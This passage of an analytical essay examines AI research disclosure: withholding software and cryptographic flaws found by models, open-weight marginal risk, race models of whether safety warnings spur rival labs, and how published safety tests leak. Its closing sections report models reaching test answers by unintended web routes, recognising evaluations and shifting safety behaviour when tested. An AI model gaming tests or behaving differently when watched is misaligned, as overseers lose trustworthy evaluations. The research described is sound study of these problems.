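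Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the lessons of software security transfer easily to AI, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits instead of faulty code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, a useful and very old habit that a software update can't remove.

Software that detects AI-generated speech or text offers a partial defence, but forgers can test their work against it. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover that writes fake news, partly to learn to detect such articles. When they removed the articles their detector caught, it had more trouble with the rest, unless they trained it on many of those that remained. Even a good detector may be impractical, because catching a fake voice on the telephone might require monitoring everybody's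 calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main examples, from 2019, were fake text and fake voices. AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, which, unlike fake text and voices, can be patched. An important kind of AI misuse therefore now falls within software security, the field where disclosure works best.

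Kerckhoffs's principle also fits some parts of an AI system better than others. A cipher survives the theft of its design because the owner can change the key. A dangerous model has no equivalent to the key, so whoever steals the weights has the dangerous ability, and the developer cannot take it back. The principle applies more naturally to the safeguards around a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If a researcher reports a way past the filters, the developer can change the filters for every user at once, although a slightly different request may still get through.

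### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It withheld the details of nearly all the flaws, explaining that over 99% of them had not yet been patched.

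The public thus learned what the model could do, while the people responsible for each program learned what was wrong with it. About 50 partner organisations also received access to the model so that they could search their own software. Anthropic calls this effort Project Glasswing. (The announcement showed competitors how far Anthropic had got, and Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses it as an example of a warning that might spur them on.)

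According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company follows the software industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, which can itself reveal the flaw to attackers. By the time of the update, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

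Organisations with staff to spare coped well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. The maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them and knew of patches for 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

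Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source flaws of all degrees of severity. A post on a security mailing list, Openwall (2026), preserves the figures from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

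The backlog tripled even though the share with a patch doubled. These figures probably overstate the problem, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms. But even if all 3,225 were false, maintainers would have patched only about a third of the remaining 1,862. Outside reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 flaws by November, and most of these were still waiting to be reported to a maintainer.

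Coordinated disclosure works when attackers are unlikely to find a flaw before defenders have fixed it. AI makes flaws easier to find and slows fixes by overwhelming maintainers with reports. Anthropic expects that many companies will soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview. Attackers with such a model could find the same flaws themselves, so keeping the details secret would protect users for less time. Publishing the details early would still be worse, because it would also help attackers who have no such model. Giving maintainers more money and staff would help more than any change to the publication date.

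Bruce Schneier criticized the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models.

A public ledger now addresses part of the complaint about trust. Each of its 7,349 entries is a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description of one flaw. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the hash, but changing even one letter of the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the earlier entry. Until then, a hash cannot show that the flaw is real or serious. Another limit is that the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records.

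### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Weaknesses in cryptography take longer to repair than most software flaws, because a few algorithms protect websites, banks and private messages worldwide. How much an AI company should disclose about a weakness depends on whether anyone uses the algorithm and whether the attack is practical.

Anthropic had published some findings of this kind without much danger. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company also had results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind a leading type of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It shared them with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them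 two weeks later. On the day of publication, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that the new attack would need vastly more computation against current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It would also need a large quantum computer.

A separate set of discoveries was handled very differently. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

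On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

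Withholding the method hurts defenders less here than withholding the details of a software flaw would. Programmers have to know where a flaw is to repair it, but an organisation can replace a weak cipher without knowing how anyone would break it, because the new standards already exist and rest on different mathematics. Attackers could use a published method for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, but *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Even a prompt switch will not protect messages that attackers have already copied.

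Attackers may well find the weaknesses without help, since two companies did so independently. They could also steal the companies' work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that American intelligence officials feared theft by China. These risks make secrecy temporary, but publishing the method would still help the many groups that have neither a comparable model nor the skill to steal the results.

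Whether to name the algorithms is harder to decide. With the names, organisations could replace the most exposed systems first and independent cryptographers could estimate the danger. But attackers would also learn where to look, and that a search there would succeed. The joint statement gives no reason for leaving the names out.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how the silence allowed increasingly dire rumours to spread, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Many people also confused the secret discovery with the published lattice research. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the two were "not in the same ballpark". He confirmed that the secret discovery was new and valid, but said the public should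 not worry about their bank accounts.

Rumours had begun before the lattice results came out. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that announcing an expert group to give measured advice itself fuelled speculation. Knodel advises commentators to wait for the experts. That would have helped in November, when a full assessment was days away, but it helps less with the December discovery because nobody has said when the details will come out. Governments also had to speak publicly if they wanted thousands of organisations to change their cryptography quickly.

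Researchers can keep a method secret and still look for new ones. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosure but argues that slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). VandeHei reported that the US government had asked AI companies to pause this research, but the NSA has disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

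### Open weights and marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights goes further than publishing a description of a flaw, because it gives people all of the model's abilities, including the ability to find flaws. The developer cannot recall the copies, monitor how people use them, or stop anyone from retraining them to comply with requests that the model used to refuse.

The harm this adds depends on what people could do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* around this comparison. They call the difference marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to that from closed models and older technology such as search engines. Their method has six steps:

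1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Find out how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Examine how well existing defences work against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse or more common.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

An open model can write convincing fraudulent emails, but criminals already wrote them without one, and an email filter can block a suspicious link whether a person or a model wrote the message. The marginal risk, meaning the risk the open model adds, may therefore be much smaller than a demonstration of its writing would suggest. Kapoor and colleagues found that the studies available in 2024 were not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models, partly because different researchers had examined different steps in assessing it.

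OpenAI tried to measure the risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" level of risk in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to publish the weights. The developers of many other leading open models, especially Chinese ones, often publish no comparable results, so outsiders have less evidence about the risks of those models.

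Measuring each release against existing open models can miss the combined effect of many releases. If ten developers in turn publish a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, although together they have added a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this reasoning when they told researchers to choose a rule for the whole field. Comparing an open model with a closed one can also mislead, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and block accounts.

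The best open models now trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. When a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, defenders have some months to prepare before anyone can download an open model with the same ability. Project Glasswing used such a period, but nearly seven months after the announcement, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them.

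An open model as strong as Mythos Preview would help defenders too, since any maintainer could use it to search their own code for flaws. But maintainers can now find flaws faster than they can check and repair them, and they have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that they have missed. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model, and people could remove whatever safeguards an open version had. For hacking, then, publishing such a model's weights would probably favour attackers at first. The advantage could shift to defenders later if programmers used equally good models to remove flaws before releasing their software.

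Despite these risks, publishing a model's weights has large benefits for independent research. Scientists can use the weights to examine the model's inner workings and repeat each other's experiments on a version that the developer cannot change or withdraw. They can also look for failures without asking permission, which matters given the restrictive terms of service that Hall and colleagues describe. A developer could give selected researchers similar access in private, but it would then control who can scrutinize the model.

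Some of this research may make open models safer to publish. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from their models' training data. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the subject, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The method would probably work less well against hacking, because a model uses the same skills to find flaws in its owner's code as in other people's.

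## Can a safety warning speed up rival developers?

A disclosure that is useless to attackers can still help a competitor. A rival developer may learn from it how to build something, or learn only that someone else has built it, which can be reason enough to hurry. Developers in a hurry have less time for precautions. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, it said that publishing the evidence could speed up other developers.

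### Shared know-how and narrower leads

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if AI developers published their code and scientific ideas as soon as they had them. Rivals would then differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader would have a smaller lead. Bostrom expected this openness to speed up the field only modestly. He worried more that the leader's advantage would become too small to let it pause.

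Suppose that making an advanced system safe adds six months to its development. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can do the extra work and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would have to give up its lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The same applies to safeguards that make a system slower or less capable. The more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

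Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, since developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. He thought openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

A safety report can mix these kinds of information. For example, a description of how a developer monitors the AI agents that do its research may also show rivals how it organises those agents. But leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did when Bostrom was writing, so a safety warning may reveal more to rivals about how far ahead the sender is than about its techniques.

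### When teams know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

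How much risk a team takes also depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

- If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the chance is zero.
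- If each team knows only its own capability, it is 1 in 3.
- If both capabilities are public, it is 5 in 12.

A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning, and in this example it gains nothing by cutting safety. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it expects to be behind. When capabilities are public, what matters is the gap between the teams. With an enmity of 1 the follower has nothing to lose and drops all precautions, so the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. The formulas give these results for three pairs of teams:

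| Capabilities of the two teams | Winner's safety if each knows only its own | Winner's safety if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.8 and 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 30% | 50% |

Making every team's capability public makes the race safer when one team is far ahead, but much more dangerous when two strong teams are close. In this example, the added danger outweighs the added safety on average. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. They also found that making capabilities public could be safer than each team knowing only its own, if enmity was low and capability mattered little compared with risk-taking.

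### How luck changes the result

In that race the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this assumption because research also depends on luck, so a higher score only improves a team's chance of winning. The paper calls the strength of this effect decisiveness and writes it as m. If two teams have scores k1 and k2, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k1 − k2))), where e is about 2.718.

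Suppose two teams are level and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1. If m is 10, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%, which may be worth the danger. If m is 2, its chance rises only to 55%. Close rivals therefore have much less reason to cut safety when m is low and luck matters more, which removes the main disadvantage of public knowledge. Public knowledge also still lets a team that is far behind see that racing is pointless. In one set of simulations, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

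Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. Frontier AI models have features of both, since developers improve them partly through predictable increases in computing power, but a new idea can still change which developer leads. Nobody has measured m for AI, so we can't tell from the theory whether publishing capabilities would make today's race safer.

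Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War cases. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Credible disclosure of the true number might have prevented some of this build-up.

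The launch of the Sputnik satellite offers the opposite lesson. The US government had given its own satellite programme low priority, but sped it up once the Soviet achievement was public and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 without prompting its rivals to race. These cases show that the effects in the model can occur, but not how often they do. Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik came in the same month, which makes it hard to separate their effects on American policy.

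Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how people behave in a race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired 338 participants, who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind.

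The experiment was designed to test whether a higher maximum risk or a person's taste for risk would change behaviour, and it found no support for either idea. The effect of falling behind, which it was not designed to test, was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. All the participants could see how their opponent was doing, so the experiment can't show whether hiding this would have made them more careful.

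### A warning with two audiences

Armstrong and Emery-Xu assume that teams either know each other's capabilities or don't, without anyone choosing what to disclose. Ding studies a laboratory that has found a danger in its own model and must choose whether to warn people. Defenders learn from the warning that the danger is real and can protect against it. A rival laboratory learns this too, which gives it a reason to be cautious. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also has reason to suspect that the first laboratory has made progress worth trying to match.

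Six quantities determine what happens:

- q is the share of laboratories with a dangerous finding that are advanced.
- u is how likely the rival must think it that the sender is advanced before accelerating pays. Proof of the danger raises u, because it makes rushing look riskier.
- b is the sender's benefit from warning. It includes the lower risk of an accident and any outside reward.
- K_H is what an advanced sender loses if the rival accelerates.
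- K_L is what a less advanced sender loses. It is smaller than K_H, because that sender has less of a lead to protect.
- C is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, for example by checking the finding and removing hazardous details. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and C.

A laboratory warns if the benefit of warning exceeds the cost plus the loss it expects from the rival's response. If the rival accelerates after a fraction x of warnings, the share of advanced laboratories that warn is (b − K_H × x) / C, and the share of other laboratories that warn is (b − K_L × x) / C. Because K_H is larger than K_L, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than the others whenever there is any chance that the rival will accelerate.

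Ding then works out how often the rival accelerates. If q is no higher than u, it never does. Otherwise there is a threshold:

T = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

The rival accelerates after a fraction b / T of warnings if b is below T, and after every warning if b is T or more.

In an example with invented numbers, q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and C = 5. The threshold is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8. In a group of 1,000 laboratories that have each found a danger, 600 are advanced and 400 are not.

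| | Benefit b = 1.4 | Benefit b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 48 (8%) | 72 (12%) |
| Other laboratories that warn | 72 (18%) | 108 (27%) |
| Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings followed by acceleration | 60 | 135 |

Raising the benefit by 50% produces 50% more warnings, but the rival accelerates more than twice as often, even though it is no more convinced than before that the sender is advanced.

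The rival's belief stays at 40% because that is the only level at which the rival is willing to accelerate sometimes and hold back sometimes. Suppose the benefit is 1.4 and the rival never accelerated. Advanced laboratories would then have no special reason to stay silent, so 60% of warnings would come from them, and the rival would want to accelerate every time. But if the rival accelerated every time, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.4, so all advanced laboratories would stay silent and the rival would have no lead to chase. At 50%, just enough advanced laboratories stay silent to leave the rival indifferent between accelerating and holding back.

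A higher benefit upsets this balance because it leads more of the advanced laboratories to warn. If the benefit rose to 2.1 and the rival still accelerated only half the time, about 51% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, which would make accelerating clearly worthwhile for the rival. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which discourages advanced laboratories from warning until their share of warnings falls back to 40%.

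An official who rewarded warnings could therefore see more of them, with the same accuracy and from the same mix of laboratories, without noticing that the race had sped up. The exact 40% depends on all rivals having the same costs. Ding shows that if their costs differ, the belief rises somewhat as the benefit grows, but less than it would if rivals did not adjust.

If publication were compulsory, all 1,000 laboratories would report, so silence would no longer have an effect. Advanced laboratories would produce 60% of the reports, and the rival would accelerate after every report. Defenders would also learn of every danger, so the overall effect on safety would depend on how much they could do about those dangers.

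If the benefit is no greater than K_L, voluntary warnings may also stop completely, because every laboratory expects its rival to treat any warning as proof of an advanced project. Ding considers this outcome unstable, since less advanced laboratories with low costs would gain the most from warning when others do not.

### When warnings still make an accident less likely

Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by letting defenders prepare, but it can also raise that chance by prompting a rival developer to speed up. In Ding's numerical example, preparation lowers the chance by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4. With those numbers, warnings reduce the risk on average if the rival accelerates after fewer than three quarters of them.

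Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories if lowering that risk is the sender's only benefit from warning. The sender pays to prepare the warning and may lose business if the rival speeds up. If it warns anyway, the reduction in risk must be worth more to it than these costs, so the warning must reduce the risk even after accounting for the rival's response.

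AI developers often benefit from issuing a warning in other ways. It may bring them publicity, and OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview as "fear-based marketing". A warning might also protect a developer's own customers while speeding up the race and so endangering everyone else. In either case, the developer could have good reasons to issue a warning that makes an accident more likely.

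Rewards for warnings can still help, up to a point. A laboratory ignores the harm that an accident would do to others, so it may warn too seldom. In Ding's example, the chance of an accident is 3.6% if nobody can issue warnings, and it changes with the size of the reward as follows:

| Outside reward for a warning | Chance that the rival accelerates after it | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
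|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

The best reward is 1.725, and a much larger one would cancel out its own benefit. If the laboratory had more to lose from an accident, the best reward would be smaller. Above a certain potential loss, it would be zero, because the laboratory would already have enough reason to warn. No government could calculate the best reward for AI today, because it would need to know how strongly rivals respond to a warning and how much danger their response creates.

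### Telling only the defenders

A confidential report can warn defenders without alerting the rival. Ding assumes it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning and so benefits the sender a little less. In the example with 1,000 laboratories, suppose a public warning is still worth 1.4 and a confidential one is worth 1.3. Under Ding's formulas, the rival then accelerates after only 5% of public warnings instead of 50%, and the number of laboratories that report the danger, publicly or confidentially, rises from 120 to 264.

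All the less advanced laboratories that report do so publicly. Of the advanced ones, 72 warn publicly and 84 report in confidence, so 40% of public warnings again come from advanced laboratories. Confidentiality reduces an advanced laboratory's benefit by 0.1 but avoids a 5% chance of losing 2, an expected loss of 0.1, so either choice is equally good. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would choose confidentiality, and the rival would then have no reason to accelerate after a public warning.

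In Ding's example, adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The calculation assumes that nothing leaks to the rival and that defenders act on what they hear in confidence. It also treats the public only as defenders, so it leaves out any harm from leaving voters, journalists and independent scientists uninformed.

### What the theory of warnings leaves out

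Ding assumes that a laboratory has one rival and issues one warning, which proves the danger and directly reveals nothing else. Real announcements usually contain more. Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning about Mythos Preview, so competitors could read about the model's abilities instead of inferring them. When a developer has already released a model, rivals can test it themselves. Warnings therefore probably reveal most about unreleased models.

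There is little evidence about how often real warnings speed up rival developers. A week after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. The programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Giving defenders better tools is also different from rushing to build a more dangerous model.

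Another episode shows that news of progress can prompt a competitor to act quickly. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours were about mathematics, though, and a safety warning would also have given OpenAI a reason for caution.

The model also leaves out lawmakers. A public warning may persuade a government to restrict all developers, which could slow the race more than the warning speeds it up. Over several years, companies could also learn how their rivals usually respond, or agree on a common policy about warnings.

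### How visible progress can slow a race

News of a competitor's progress can discourage a company as well as spur it on. Ding's result depends on the rival having a realistic chance of catching up. If the sender's lead were insurmountable, evidence of it would make the rival less inclined to invest further. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes earlier research in which companies disclose their progress to show strength or drive out cautious competitors. Such deterrence is more plausible against small AI companies than among the leading developers, which are close enough to each other to keep trying.

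Sharing knowledge can also encourage restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on rivalry between great powers, analyses a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Bostrom worried that sharing knowledge narrows the gap between competitors, but here the leader chooses what to share and gets a commitment in exchange.

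Companies could also make losing the race matter less by pledging to share their profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose each team promises half of any enormous profits to causes that all the teams value as much as their own gains. This halves the effective enmity, and in the close race between capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, the winner's safety would double from 10% to 20%. A larger pledge would increase safety further. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

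The strongest argument for visibility is that companies cannot slow down together unless they can check on each other. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two rival developers. Further development raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Past a certain level of risk, each company would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past that level, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If each finds out only after a delay, a company that stops alone may gain nothing before disaster strikes, so both may keep racing until it does.

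This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues largely because of timing. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies watch each other and respond, so information also makes it possible for one company's restraint to lead the other to hold back.

Information about released models may not be enough to hold companies to an agreed pace. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers companies that agree to advance no faster than safety research does, but can see each other's models only some time after they are built. Suppose the delay is six months and one company secretly doubles its pace. By the time its rival finds out, the company is ahead by six months of progress at the agreed pace. A longer delay would allow a larger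 lead, which makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

Shortening the delay helps only when the danger is moderate. Companies that see little risk to their own profits race however well they can observe each other, while those that see a very high risk can keep to the slower pace even with long delays. Because the companies in this model care only about their profits, a disaster that mainly hurt other people would give them less reason to slow down.

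Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can even backfire when companies partly distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* considers companies that may suspect their rival would never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both might be willing to stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection can then tempt each company to keep going until it sees the other stop, because waiting has become less risky. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still.

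To verify that rivals are slowing down, companies would need to know how fast those rivals are advancing and what they have built but not released. They would not need to know how to build it. But without an agreement to slow down, a company could use the same information to see that it was falling behind.

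## Can publishing safety tests spoil them?

A safety test is informative only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it does elsewhere. Publishing the test can change that, even if no attacker or rival developer uses it.

### How a published test loses value

Developers train models on text copied from the public web, so once a test's questions and answers appear there, later models may give the answers from memory. Developers can filter out exact copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions can still reveal the answers.

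A model with web access may also come across the answers during the test. Anthropic corrected a score in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had reached 11 answers on a public web-search test in unintended ways. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A developer can also train towards a test without using its questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment designed to find signs of this. Researchers had made small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. On the changed tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so training towards the originals may not explain the whole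 drop.

A spoiled test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what the test measures. If the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge leak, the model seems more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the leaked test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, the model may seem safer than it is, which is the worse mistake.

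### A measurement of leaked questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also measured leaks in four base models, which have completed the first and longest stage of training but have not yet been taught to converse. The researchers gave each model some solved examples from a public test and one new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model reproduced all of it, together with the reference answer.

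The researchers used 20 tests, including HumanEval (programming) and OpenBookQA (school science). They then recalculated each model's average score, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
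| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It sometimes wrote out the questions in their original order, and once reproduced a spelling mistake, which suggests that the test itself was in its training data.

The last column probably understates what the models can do, because they might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Judging by the figures, it answered about 92% of those questions correctly, and about 86% of the rest. Memory may therefore have added far less to its score than the 74 points the recalculation takes away. But ERNIE may also have seen some of the remaining questions in training without reproducing them word for word.

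*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that shows how much leaked tests can raise scores. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six complete tests, each repeated three times. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those tests and the second 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%. Leaking the tests thus raised the average score by more than half as much as the large dataset did, with about a hundredth of the data.

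Publishing a test makes a leak possible but not inevitable. The DeepSeek and Tencent models reproduced little of the same public tests, and none of the four models reproduced a complete question from MATH-500, another mathematics test. All 20 tests measure general abilities, so these results don't show how often safety tests leak.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise that it is in a test without having seen the questions. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They then used the answers to score each transcript on how much it looked like a test.

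The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50% and perfect recognition 100%. The models ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. The choice of transcripts affects such results, because every model that judged them tended to find those written by Claude models more like real use.

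Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, but not whether models notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. They cite other studies in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered its internal signals about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports such signals in all six models examined. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it would act as its developer intends) because the model so often said it was being tested. METR (2026) recommended investigating the problem more deeply when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

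None of this research shows how much publishing tests helps models recognise them. Journalists described Anthropic's fictional blackmail scenario in detail, so later models' training data probably includes accounts of it. But a model may also recognise an unpublished test because the situation seems contrived. Keeping tests secret would not solve that problem, though making them more realistic might.

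### Keeping the questions private

Evaluators can publish a test's method and scores, perhaps with a few sample questions, and keep the rest private. This protects the test, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, the answer key is right or the scoring is consistent.

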